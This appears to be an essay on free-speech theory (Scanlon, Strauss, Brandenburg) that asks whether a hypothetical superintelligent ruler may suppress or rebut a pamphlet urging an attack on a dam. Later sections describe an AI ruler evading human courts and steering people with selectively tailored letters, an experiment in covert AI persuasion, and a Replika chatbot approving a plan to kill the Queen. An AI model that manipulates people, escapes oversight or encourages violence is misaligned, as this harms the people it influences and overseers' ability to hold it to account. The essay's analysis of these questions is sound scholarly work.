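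Other courts have been less protective. DeRay Mckesson, the defendant in *Mckesson v. Doe*, won in the trial court, but an appeals panel reversed that ruling in 2026. On July 30, the full Fifth Circuit voted ten to six not to reconsider (*Ford v. Mckesson*, 2026). Mckesson therefore faces a trial over a rock or piece of concrete that somebody threw at a police officer during a 2016 protest in Baton Rouge. Nobody has identified the thrower or knows whether that person ever heard Mckesson speak. Judge James Ho, who voted with the majority, thought there was ample evidence for a jury to treat the case as trespass, because Mckesson had allegedly led demonstrators onto a highway. Judge Don Willett objected in dissent that the court was substituting foreseeability for intent.

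The persuasion principle gives Mckesson little help because the claim against him isn't that he persuaded the thrower. Oddly, his position might have been stronger if he had published an essay a month before the protest recommending that people throw rocks at the police, since *Brandenburg* would probably have protected him.

Purpose is also in dispute in the lawsuits over Donald Trump's speech before the Capitol riot. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lee v. Trump* (2026), Judge Amit Mehta refused to dismiss the claims on free speech grounds, relying on *Brandenburg* and distinguishing *Hess* and *Claiborne*. Trump has since argued that under *Counterman*, the Supreme Court's decision on threats, the plaintiffs must show he intended to incite violence. The law professor Strasser complains that courts reach "radically different results in relevantly similar cases" and blames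 the Supreme Court for leaving them without guidance.

### Harms that take years

Even a court that applied the test perfectly would sometimes let a disaster happen. Suppose a magazine for dam engineers publishes thoughtful essays over ten years, arguing that a dam is a crime against its river and that a conscientious engineer would open the gates. The water company replies to every essay. In the eleventh year, an engineer who has read both sides opens the gates, and four thousand people drown.

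There was ample time for readers to reflect and for opponents to reply. If officials had known which engineer was going to act, they could have moved him to a desk job. But suppose they knew only that one of the magazine's four hundred subscribers would. Anyone who thinks they should have closed the magazine in the tenth year has to argue that it was necessary to protect the four thousand people, and can't argue that the readers were unable to judge, since they judged with unusual care.

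Large audiences cause a different problem. Suppose two million people hear a radio talk in favour of attacking dams, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack within the next five years. We should expect about two attempts, and the probability of at least one is about 86 percent. Yet an attack isn't imminent on any particular day. If a reply persuaded enough listeners to halve the expected number of attempts, the probability of at least one would still be about 63 percent. If the police could stop only speech that threatened imminent harm, they could stop a speaker whose crowd was about to break one window, but not the broadcast. How soon a harm will come is a poor guide to how bad or how probable it is.

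American courts used to have a test that took account of both the gravity of a harm and its probability. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The main opinion adopted Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which the government could restrict speech if the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified doing so to avoid the danger. This would allow the government to act against both the magazine and the radio talk. But overthrowing the government is such a grave evil that even a tiny probability of it could justify a great deal of censorship. The prosecution in *Dennis* relied heavily on the defendants' teaching of works by Marx and Lenin.

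The history of *Dennis* is a good argument for keeping imminence as a rule of thumb. Officials can tell fairly well whether the people with crowbars are about to use them, but they are much worse at predicting what a magazine will lead to in ten years. A rule that makes them wait will prevent many mistakes, even if it occasionally permits a catastrophe. But because this argument rests on distrust of officials' predictions, it would have less force against a ruler able to predict the act. It also doesn't show that the magazine's readers have a right to the essays regardless of the consequences.

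### Strauss's override

Strauss and Scanlon both admit that a government may suppress an argument when the stakes are high enough, but they disagree about what the government is doing when it suppresses one.

Strauss thinks the value of autonomy itself helps to determine when consequences are severe enough to override the persuasion principle, and that this avoids open-ended balancing. His comparison with lying suggests that one could ask whether officials would be justified in lying to people to prevent the same harm.

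This excludes many of the reasons officials might give. Hardly anyone thinks a government may lie to its citizens to reduce the cost of medicine or make them gamble less, so those aims wouldn't justify suppression either. We can rule them out without calculating the benefits. But before the Normandy landings in 1944, British officials spread false information about where the Allies would invade. Some of it misled the British public as well as the Germans, and few people have resented this since. The deception served one urgent purpose for a limited time, and the people it misled could later learn the truth and understand the reason for it. A ban on the dam pamphlet might pass the same test if it lasted a week, while engineers lowered a dangerously full reservoir.

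But the test relies on judgments about lying that may be no clearer than the ones it is supposed to replace. It is easier to justify lying to one man with a van full of dynamite than to everyone who might have read a pamphlet, and people will disagree about how many lives must be at stake to justify the second lie. Officials cannot avoid some weighing, even if they have to leave out most of the usual considerations.

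Strauss's view also leaves readers less secure. A censor who overrides the principle still claims to be governing normally, and can tell readers that their autonomy received all the respect it was due. The next censor can cite the precedent and ask for a slightly lower threshold. The principle already applies when the government is right about the harm, so readers' protection depends on how much greater the harm must be before the principle stops applying, and the people most worried about the dam will decide that.

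### Scanlon's change of authority

Scanlon refused to write an exception for emergencies into the Millian principle. He accepted that in a grave enough emergency a government might be right to suppress an argument because people would find it convincing. But he thought that such a government would no longer be exercising the legitimate authority of a democracy, because autonomous citizens could not recognise a power to do this.

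In May 1863, during the American Civil War, soldiers arrested Clement Vallandigham, a former congressman, for a speech in Ohio against the war. A military commission sentenced him to prison, but President Abraham Lincoln sent him behind Confederate lines instead. Lincoln defended the arrest by asking whether he had to shoot "a simple-minded soldier boy who deserts" while leaving alone the agitator who persuaded him to. He also argued that the Constitution permits measures during a rebellion that it doesn't permit in peacetime, so he claimed to be using authority he had always had. Someone who follows Scanlon could agree that the army had to be saved, and even that Vallandigham had to be silenced, but would deny that Lincoln could claim ordinary democratic authority for silencing him.

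This way of describing emergencies has advantages over Strauss's. It gives a government a strong reason to end the suspension, since every further day without ordinary authority needs a new justification. It also explains why people can later see a necessary act of censorship as shameful rather than as a routine use of power. And it doesn't require readers to pretend that the government respected their judgment when it took the pamphlet away.

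But Scanlon's view gives officials very little guidance. It describes their position after they suspend the principle but not when they should suspend it, and Cohen-Almagor's complaint that Scanlon never defined a near catastrophe applies fully here. Strauss's comparison with lying will be more help to an official who has to decide about the pamphlet by six o'clock.

The change of authority is also strangely drastic for a small emergency. Suppose a council seizes a hundred pamphlets on Friday to protect one village, and returns them on Monday when the danger has passed. It is hard to believe that the council also lost its authority to collect taxes during those days. If it lost authority only over the pamphlets, Scanlon's view is much closer to Strauss's. Both views then allow the council to take the pamphlets, and they disagree only about what it owes the readers on Monday. On Strauss's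 view, the council may have to show that the danger was great enough, but on Scanlon's, showing this would not be enough to make the seizure an exercise of legitimate authority. A printer who had hidden a few copies would therefore not have defied any authority that Scanlon thinks autonomous citizens had to recognise.

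## Would the principles bind a superintelligent ruler that respects human autonomy?

Suppose a superintelligent AI has governed the world, including the valley, for forty years. It wants people to decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. It has no financial stake in the water company and no rivals to silence, and it is very rarely wrong. It reads the dam pamphlet and correctly predicts that one reader will find it convincing and try to destroy the dam within a month. May it take the pamphlet away?

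The answer has to come mainly from what Scanlon and Strauss wrote about human governments, because most writing on AI and free speech is about other questions. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, surveys the algorithms that determine what people see on social media and asks whether chatbot output deserves protection as speech. Other scholars ask whether a superintelligent government could be legitimate at all. None of this work tests the Millian principle or the persuasion principle against such a ruler.

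### Authority or only power?

Scanlon's 1972 argument limits a government to the powers that people could recognise it as having while still regarding themselves as autonomous. This limit depends on what autonomous people could accept, so the officials need not be human. If the ruler claims a right to make laws for the valley, the limit applies to it too. It then has no more right than a town council to ban the pamphlet on the ground that it might persuade readers to do harm.

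But the ruler might claim no such right. An occupying army can control a city without anyone, even its own general, believing it is the city's legitimate government. If the ruler merely uses its power to stop people, proving that it lacks the authority to seize pamphlets doesn't contradict anything it has claimed.

Strauss's argument still applies to such a ruler. His principle mentions only governments, but it rests on the wrong of controlling what other people reason from, which a ruler can do without being a government. A ruler that takes the pamphlet out of a letterbox takes over part of the reader's thinking, whether or not it claims a right to. Godfrey-Smith's version of Scanlon's view also applies, because it covers interference by institutions and social norms as well as by law. A ruler committed to respecting autonomy already accepts most of the premises of either argument.

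It may not be enough for the ruler to leave the pamphlet alone. In *Two Concepts of Free Speech*, the philosopher Pettit distinguishes unhindered speech, which nobody interferes with, from protected speech, which others would face real obstacles in trying to stop. He imagines a society where an alpha class could silence the betas but indulgently lets them say what they like. Pettit denies that the betas have free speech, because they speak only by permission, even if the alphas are firmly resolved never to interfere. He also rules out protection that depends on the whim of a benevolent autocrat, because it leaves people unprotected against the autocrat.

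Pettit takes this idea from an old republican tradition. When the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, it kept the power to impose such taxes. The clergyman Richard Price concluded that Parliament was still the colonists' master, even if a kindly one. *Digital Domination*, a 2025 paper on AI and republican liberty, likewise holds that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, and that they need ways to hold more powerful parties to account.

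On this view the ruler would have to give up its power over the pamphlet. It could hand the presses and the postal service to people it can't command, and let a human court suspend it for interfering. But a superintelligence could probably evade the court. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates people who can't effectively contest its actions, and that its greater ability makes contesting them very difficult.

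This standard may be too demanding, because the ruler could fail it just by being much cleverer than everyone else. A reader in the valley may also care more about getting the pamphlet than about what guarantees its delivery. Still, the ruler has a practical reason to want real protection for speech. Pettit points out that when the law protects speakers, their silence can also mean something, since they could safely have objected. A ruler that wants to know whether people accept its decisions can't learn much from their silence if they think it might punish them for objecting.

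### Reasons that depend on bad officials

Much of the usual case for free speech is about the failings of human governments, and it weakens if the ruler is reliable:

- Mill argued that censors may be wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought discussion was the best available way of finding the truth, compared with letting some arbiter declare it. This ruler might be a better arbiter than any Mill had in mind.
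- Theories of distrust have little force against a ruler that is not malicious, corrupt or incompetent.
- The ruler would not mistake the angler who writes for her fishing club for someone who wants violence, although she would have to believe this before she felt safe.

Mill thought people understand a true opinion better after hearing it attacked, and this might be so even under an infallible ruler. Villagers who have read the case for dynamite may see more clearly what is wrong with it. But the ruler could weigh this benefit against the lives at risk.

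The strength of democratic arguments for free speech depends on how much the ruler leaves for people to decide. If people still vote on dams, for example, they need to be free to argue about them. If the ruler decides everything, then on Baker's view its laws lack legitimacy even if it protects speech, because he thought legal legitimacy requires constitutional democracy as well as broad freedom of speech.

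Arguments from the hearer's standing don't depend on officials making mistakes. A more accurate censor would still be choosing which evidence people see in order to make them reach a conclusion, which is what Scanlon and Strauss object to.

However, even for human governments, these arguments support only a strong presumption against restricting speech. Some of its strength comes from facts Cohen cites about officials, such as their dislike of criticism, so the presumption is weaker for a reliable ruler than for a human government.

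Scanlon's later view helps to show how much weaker the case for limiting a trustworthy ruler's powers is. On this view, limits on a government must protect important interests without sacrificing too much else. Readers' interests are less vulnerable under a trustworthy ruler, so there is less reason to limit its powers. But a very capable ruler can usually save the villages without suppressing the pamphlet, so the limits also sacrifice much less.

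### A good record and no consent

Scanlon argued that a government could not normally screen everyone's reading the way trusted friends might, because citizens haven't agreed to it and can't judge first-hand how reliable the officials are.

The ruler may be able to answer the point about reliability. Citizens who trust a human government have to allow for whoever takes office next, but here the same ruler stays in power and has a forty-year record. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge this without following the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record. Someone who has studied the ruler's record might have better grounds for trusting it about pamphlets than for trusting their oldest friends.

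But the ruler would find it hard to compile a record of successful censorship, because if it removes every pamphlet it considers dangerous, nobody finds out which ones really were. Nobody attacks the dam whether the ban worked or the pamphlet was harmless. To test its judgment, the ruler would have to write down its predictions, let the pamphlets circulate and publish the results, which would mean letting some attackers get as far as the dam's access road.

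Rost adds that a superintelligent ruler's actions would change the circumstances in which people assess it, and that it could shape the measures they use. An honest ruler wouldn't rig those measures, but if it could also remove arguments, people couldn't tell from the remaining ones whether it had removed good criticisms of its record. It would therefore have to establish its record before getting the power to remove arguments, and someone else would have to keep that record.

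Even a perfect record would not give a ruler the consent of the people it rules. Rost cites the political philosopher David Estlund, who used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better have a right to command. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to force the patient to eat it.

Perhaps people could vote to give the ruler this power. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people normally authorise leaders on conditions and can change their minds, but that nobody may feel qualified to resist a judgment that everyone considers superintelligent. People would then defer blindly. This is a real danger, though people can accept all of an adviser's predictions and still reject the advice. A villager might agree that the pamphlet adds one in ten thousand to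 the chance of a flood, and still prefer that risk to having someone edit her post.

Consent matters less when the ruler is protecting people from each other. If the victims' objection is right, the ruler could enforce a narrow ban on urging attacks on dams once the villagers had authorised it, even if a neighbour had voted against it. A standing power to remove any speech the ruler expects to do harm is much harder to authorise, because the villagers would no longer know what kinds of argument were being removed, and these might include arguments for taking the power back.

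### Shielding people who ask for it

The ruler could instead offer to screen what individuals read, at their request. A man who has just left a violent movement, and knows how easily his old friends could talk him back into it, might ask the ruler to hold back arguments for political violence for six months. This is Scanlon's agreement with a more capable friend, and it conflicts with neither principle if the man can review and end it.

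The arrangement should lapse unless he renews it. *When Autonomy Breaks*, another paper from 2025, describes a hypothetical, highly intelligent AI that offers people relief from the fatigue of making decisions in exchange for their autonomy, and suggests that many would accept for convenience. Without a renewal requirement, someone could agree at twenty and still be bound at fifty without having reconsidered.

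Review also requires some way of finding out what the ruler has withheld. The ruler could keep a sealed list and open it when the six months are over, or show the list to someone the man trusts. It should not withhold arguments against being shielded, because then each period of shielding would make him more likely to ask for another, whatever its merits. Employers should not be allowed to insist on shielding, because the choice isn't very free if only people who have signed up can get a job at the waterworks.

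None of this would do much to protect the dam. The man most likely to attack it doesn't see his openness to the pamphlet's argument as a weakness, so he won't sign up. Most of those who do will already be worried about becoming violent.

The ruler might still want to shield him for his own good, since he will probably go to prison. *Beneficent Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on how AI systems can help or fail people, lists several conditions that make paternalism unjustified, including that the person could instead have received the information needed for an informed choice. Human officials can sometimes plead that they had no time to explain or that the subject was too complicated. A superintelligence could explain almost anything to almost anyone, so it would seldom have this excuse. Shielding him to protect the villagers isn't paternalism, so the ruler would need a different justification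 for that.

### A correct prediction

A council that seizes the pamphlet takes something from its readers for an uncertain gain in safety. But the ruler knows the attack will happen, and many people will feel that this matters.

The ruler's certainty that speech will lead to harm makes no difference under the Millian principle, which has no clause about probability. It excludes the harm as a reason for restricting speech whether the attack is a remote possibility or a certainty. Strauss's principle already covers speech that is likely to persuade, so being surer than most officials doesn't exempt the ruler. Under that principle, certainty matters only in judging whether the consequences are bad enough to override it.

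A reader can judge for himself even when the ruler can predict his reaction. A mathematics teacher can predict that a good student will accept a valid proof, and the student still accepts it because it is valid. The ruler similarly predicts the reader's reaction from what he cares about and how he will weigh the argument. If the company were about to announce the dam's removal, the ruler would predict that the reader would stay at home.

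Accurate prediction allows more precise suppression. The ruler could intercept one copy out of ten thousand, so the villager who wanted to keep her own copy but have her neighbour's taken away could get her wish. If only the balance of interests matters, this is much better than a general ban, because the other 9,999 readers lose nothing.

Interception is worse for the remaining reader than a public ban. Under a ban, he would at least know that something was missing, and he would be treated like everybody else. If the ruler quietly removes his copy, he still believes he has seen what his neighbours have seen, which makes the interception much more like a lie. If the ruler tells him, the interception achieves little, because he can borrow a neighbour's copy.

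Prediction also gives the ruler better options than censorship. Unlike officials who can't tell which of a magazine's subscribers will open the floodgates, the ruler knows who will come, when and by which road, and can have someone waiting to stop him. Its foresight therefore removes the need for suppression more often than it gives a reason for it. But the ruler can't avoid the principles by locking the man up before the pamphlet arrives, because that would just be a more drastic way of keeping it from him.

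### Liars and people who are mistaken

In one version of the pamphlet, the author lies that the valley is empty. Godfrey-Smith objects to letting governments suppress political lies mainly on practical grounds. Insincerity is hard to detect, and those who would have to detect it often have interests of their own. When asked to suppose that a method could reliably detect bad faith, he conceded that he would perhaps have to accept a government ban on deliberate disinformation, because lies damage the trust on which open discussion depends. He still considers such a ban a bad path in practice.

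The ruler might have such a method. Godfrey-Smith's concession and Strauss's exception for lies would then both allow it to suppress the claim about the empty valley, while a strict reading of Scanlon's 1972 principle would not. It would only need to strike out the false sentence, since the rest of the argument is sincere. But if detecting bad faith meant examining what authors privately believe, honest people might stop publishing to avoid the examination.

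Godfrey-Smith refuses to make the same concession about honest errors, such as an author's reliance on an old census. He says there isn't even a useful thought experiment here, because if we could detect falsehood directly, we would have little need to discuss factual questions.

A superintelligent ruler comes fairly close to what he declines to imagine, at least on a question like who lives in a valley. His conclusion still seems right, but for a different reason. If the ruler knows that the villages are full, it can say so. An honest author will want to hear this, because she never meant to drown anyone, and she will probably print a correction herself. If she and her readers don't trust the ruler, they still need to discuss the facts, and removing her claim gives them no reason to change their minds. Whenever the ruler knows enough to suppress a claim accurately, it can easily correct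 the claim instead. Knowing who lives where also wouldn't settle how much a living river is worth.

### Guards, replies and arithmetic

The principles allow the ruler to guard the dam, answer the pamphlet, and arrest and punish the attacker. The ruler could also do things that a council couldn't afford, such as rebuilding the dam so that a van full of dynamite would barely damage it. It could restore the river, which would address much of the pamphlet's complaint.

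The ruler could not simply make the pamphlet hard to find. When a social media company shadowbans a post, it leaves the post online but stops recommending it, so only people who search for it will see it. Brown argues that this can frustrate speakers as much as removal does, and that it also needs a justification. Scanlon's principle mentions only legal restrictions, so the ruler would not literally violate it by moving the pamphlet to the bottom of everyone's screen. But readers would again be deciding on evidence that somebody had selected to produce a conclusion. They would not have this complaint if the pamphlet ranked low because few people were interested in dams.

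Suppose, then, that the ruler leaves the pamphlet alone and relies on stopping attackers. If it stops each attempt with probability 0.99 and its failures are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table compares this with a ruler that stops each attempt with probability 0.9999. Both success rates are invented for illustration.

| Number of attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds, if the ruler stops each with probability 0.99 | The same chance with probability 0.9999 |
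|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% |

With ten attempts, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeds. With a thousand, at least one success is practically certain, and we should expect about ten. The ruler would have to fail a hundred times less often to bring the risk from a thousand attempts down to the risk from ten.

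It could achieve the same reduction with a reply that persuaded 99 percent of the would-be attackers to stay at home. Suppression also works by reducing the number of attempts, so it could tempt even a ruler with excellent guards. How much a failure matters depends on what the attackers are trying to do. If a thousand people wanted to cut a fence and ten succeeded, that would not justify banning anything.

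The failures might not be independent. If they all came from a single sensor flaw that had a 1 percent chance of being present, a thousand attempts would carry the same 1 percent risk as one attempt. But if the flaw was present, every attacker would get through. A valley with one dam, which can burst only once, would therefore be safer than if the failures were independent, but a country with a thousand dams could lose them all.

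Perfect interception could also obstruct legal reform. *Superintelligence and Law*, a 2026 paper, warns that perfect law enforcement by AI agents could have this effect. Martin Luther King wrote his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" after being arrested for marching in defiance of a court order. Under a ruler that stopped every unlawful act, people could argue for a march like his but not hold one. The ruler should therefore reserve its strongest safeguards for preventing acts like flooding a village.

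### What each view tells the ruler to do

Suppose the ruler has published the best reply it can write to the pamphlet but still expects the pamphlet to inspire a thousand people to each attack a different dam. It can stop at most 99 percent of the attacks, so about ten villages will flood.

Under Scanlon's 1972 principle, the ruler should leave the pamphlet alone and hire more guards. The villagers' deaths don't count as a reason for a ban, however certain they are. If ten floods amount to a grave enough emergency, the ruler may be right to suppress the pamphlet, but it would do so without legitimate authority. A ruler that never claimed any authority loses nothing by admitting this, so the principle restrains it less than it would restrain a democratic government.

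Strauss would also start by protecting the pamphlet, except for any lies in it. Since he compares suppressing speech to lying, we might then ask whether the ruler would be justified in lying to all the pamphlet's readers to prevent ten floods, and many people would say yes.

On a balancing view, the ruler should compare what the readers lose with what the villagers lose, and look for a milder measure that would work. Scanlon still recognises an interest in making up one's own mind about politics. A reliable ruler's power threatens that interest less, but the interest is as important as before. With ten expected attempts, that interest would probably be enough to protect the pamphlet. With a thousand, and no better guards or replies available, a narrow and public ban seems justified, because it would take one kind of argument from readers and save ten villages. The ruler should then tell people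 what it has banned and why, and let them argue for lifting the ban.

### Watching everyone

To stop 99 percent of attackers, the ruler has to know a good deal about what people are doing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about technologies that a single person could use to devastate civilisation. He thinks a general ability to cope with them would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, though he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that he doesn't exactly argue for such surveillance. Cherwell also describes his idea of "freedom tags", worn like necklaces, with cameras pointing in several directions and AI monitoring the results.

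Scanlon's 1972 argument does not rule out the tags. A reader who wears one can still read the pamphlet and weigh its reasons, which is all that Scanlon's weak notion of autonomy requires. The Millian principle would therefore let the ruler film everybody all day to avoid banning one pamphlet, which is an odd result for a theory that begins from people's independence.

Moore (2021), in *Free Speech, Privacy, and Autonomy*, argues that autonomy supports rights to privacy as well as free speech. Moore uses this to defend limits on speech that exposes people's private lives, but it also counts against abolishing privacy to protect speech. People often work out what they think by reading things they would rather not be seen with, or by trying out a bad opinion on a friend. If everyone who opened the pamphlet could expect the police to visit, many people wouldn't read it. The ruler would then be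 deterring readers because the pamphlet might convince them, which is very close to what both principles forbid.

The ruler would do better to watch the dynamite, because sensors on the dam and a register of explosives sales would catch most attackers without recording what anybody had read. Scanlon's distinction between reasons and means is also a good guide to what the ruler may watch. Watching the means works well for dynamite because few people buy it. But if the nerve gas recipe is already widely known, the means are household ingredients, and the ruler would have to monitor every kitchen to watch them.

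The ruler would then have to choose among installing the cameras, accepting some deaths, and banning arguments for using the gas. The Millian principle rules out only the ban. Yet autonomous people might well prefer the ban, because they could still name the banned kind of argument and largely reconstruct it, whereas the cameras would leave them no place where nobody was watching. A ruler that respected their autonomy should at least ask them before installing the cameras.

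## May a superintelligent ruler persuade people itself?

Suppose the ruler leaves the pamphlet in the letterbox and sends the reader a letter of its own. In the letter, the ruler explains who lives below the dam, what a flood would do to them and how it plans to help the river. The man reads the pamphlet and the letter, and stays at home. Both principles allow the ruler to send this letter. But this ruler may be able to write a letter that almost nobody can resist, and it can write a different one to each person.

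### Why liberals prefer a reply

The political theorist Corey Brettschneider argued in a 2012 book that a government can protect hateful speech and still oppose it. According to Fox's *The Limits of Democratic Persuasion* (2016), Brettschneider distinguishes the state's power to coerce from its power to express itself. In his view, the state should let racists publish but rebut them through court judgments, public apologies, school lessons and holidays such as Martin Luther King Day. This avoids both censorship and a silence that minorities could take for complicity.

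Brettschneider argues that the state may try to change beliefs that deny people free and equal citizenship, but should leave other beliefs alone. On this view, the ruler could argue against drowning the villagers, but it should not try to talk the reader out of his opinion that the dam was a mistake.

Howard argues in *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech* that everyone has a duty to answer speech that encourages violence, because everyone has a duty to rescue people from danger when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. Since the aim is to rescue someone, a reply has to work, and a clumsy reply that makes the danger worse is itself wrong. Howard was writing about ordinary citizens, who often struggle to change anyone's mind. The ruler can write a letter with almost no effort and knows what will work, so by his argument it seems to have a duty to write the most effective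 letter it can.

Refusing to argue can also be disrespectful. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation. He meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child, but he says nothing because he thinks she can't weigh evidence. Galley considers his silence paternalistic because it treats her as something to manage. A ruler that posts guards at the dam but never tells the reader why he is wrong treats him in much the same way.

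### Ten thousand letters

Suppose the ruler writes to each of the ten thousand people who received the pamphlet. An angler gets figures on the fish in the reservoir. A father gets a photograph of the school below the dam. A man whose grandmother grew up in the drowned valley gets a copy of a letter in which she said she was glad to leave. Everything the ruler sends is true. None of the readers knows what the others received, and nearly all of them end up wanting the dam to stand.

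Scanlon objected to censorship because people would have to decide on evidence that a government had selected to support one conclusion. These readers are in a similar position. They are better off than readers under a censor, because they still have the pamphlet. But people will spend only a limited time reading about dams, and the ruler can fill all of it. In *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners*, Norton cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's point that listeners' attention is now scarcer than speech, so people can use speech to control speech. Wu's example is the Chinese government, which relies heavily on distraction and cheerleading. If the ruler published four hundred excellent replies a day, few people would get as far as the pamphlet.

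The ruler could answer that it has only given people reasons, and that predicting how they will respond doesn't take the decision away from them. That is fair if it chose the reasons for their importance. But a mathematics teacher may know that a student would accept a famous mathematician's word as readily as a valid proof. If the teacher cites the mathematician because it is quicker, that doesn't help the student judge whether the claim is true. The grandmother's letter is similar, because it has very little bearing on whether anyone should blow up a dam.

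Even good reasons can become a form of pressure. Fox describes the philosopher George Tsai's argument that giving reasons can be disrespectful when the giver distrusts the hearer's judgment and leaves the hearer no time or space to use it. Galley replies that persuasion can't displace hearers' judgment, because it succeeds only if they see for themselves why the reasons are good. He thinks persuasion can go wrong when the persuader adopts an "authoritative air" and leaves no room to argue back. Even if the ruler left plenty of room, a man who had lost forty arguments with it might not bother with the next one, and others would find it hard to tell whether he was convinced or had given up.

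### Fox's objection to stirring music

Brettschneider lets the state use emotion and rhetoric if it tells the truth and also gives reasons. He thinks that, other things being equal, it should choose the more convincing way of putting its case. Fox objects that people hold a value autonomously only if they hold it because of the considerations in its favour. If the state instils respect for others with a statue or a swelling orchestra, citizens may end up with the right value, but they haven't responded to a reason. They have also missed a chance to work out for themselves what sort of people they want to be.

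Fox doubts that the state has the authority to shape what people care about, because he argues that Joseph Raz's account of legitimate authority covers only what people do. He also distinguishes state persuasion from expert advice. States use national anthems and public holidays to persuade people, he points out, while a financial adviser does nothing similar to a client who ignores advice.

He would therefore let the state use such methods only to make people aware of relevant considerations they might otherwise overlook. His example is a film about Ireland's Magdalene laundries, institutions that effectively imprisoned tens of thousands of women and made them work without pay. The director may use music to draw attention to important testimony, but not simply to make viewers feel what the director wants them to feel.

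By this standard the ruler may send the father the photograph to remind him of the school in the valley if he has forgotten it, but not because it has calculated that a picture of children will upset him enough to persuade him. Fox admits that this distinction is fine, since the same picture can be acceptable or not depending on the sender's intention. It is especially fine for a ruler that foresees that the picture will both inform the father and upset him. One possible test is whether the ruler would still have sent the picture if it would have informed him without upsetting him.

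### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on a total of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models and then rated it again. Most models had instructions to argue for the statement. The persuasive chats lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by almost 12 points.

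Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, so present systems would gain little from writing a different letter to each of ten thousand people. Filling the conversation with factual claims helped more, but it made some models less accurate. When told to concentrate on information, GPT-4o was accurate in 62 percent of its claims, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because another model became no more convincing when the researchers told it to make things up.

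*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for cash prizes. AI shifted opinion 4.6 points further than they did. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. People were very bad at noticing falsehoods, and whether they felt their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

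When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This complicates another of Fox's arguments, that values people adopt for reasons last longer than values they absorb from rhetoric. The most persuasive conversations consisted largely of facts and arguments, yet people mostly returned to their earlier opinions. Fox could reply that an opinion about a policy isn't part of anyone's identity, or that someone who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes hasn't really weighed them.

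The threat to the dam is an act, and people's opinions are a poor guide to how they will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to support real campaigns. In the second, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. The methods that changed the most opinions didn't produce the most signatures, and supplying information about the issue produced the fewest. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already sympathised. A ruler that cared only about keeping the reader at home might therefore find that explaining itself was not the best method. But the experiments tested ways of getting people to act, and stopping them may take something different.

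None of these systems can persuade nearly everyone. In the comparison with debaters, 48 percent of the people who began by opposing a statement supported it after talking to the AI. Participants were paid to pay attention, and signing something is much easier than giving up a cause. The 2025 team estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain about 1.6 points, which is far too little to make the ruler's letters irresistible. But the ruler has had forty years with these people and can write again whenever the effect wears off. No experiment comes close to testing that, so its powers of persuasion remain an assumption.

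### The rules that AI companies have written

Two leading AI companies have published rules on how their models may influence people. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. This is close to Fox's limit. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude influences someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The company also points out that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

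The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. The ten thousand letters would break that rule even though every sentence in them is true. They would probably also fail Anthropic's test if the ruler would rather the father didn't see what it sent the angler.

Both companies wrote their rules for assistants. A ruler has an agenda almost by definition, and this one openly wants the dam to survive, so it can't simply adopt a rule against having an agenda. Written rules also guarantee little about behaviour. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, instructed an OpenAI model to argue for a policy without revealing that it was trying to persuade, and the model shifted opinion by 12.6 points.

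### Can an AI plead that its hearer chose?

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it replied that this was wise. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

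A defender of the chatbot could say that the plan was Chail's own, since the judge found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. But he was psychotic by the time he went to Windsor, so his choice was far from the free and informed act that Hart and Honoré thought could break a chain of causes. The court still held him responsible. It did not have to decide whether anyone shared the blame, because nobody had charged the company and a chatbot can't be a defendant.

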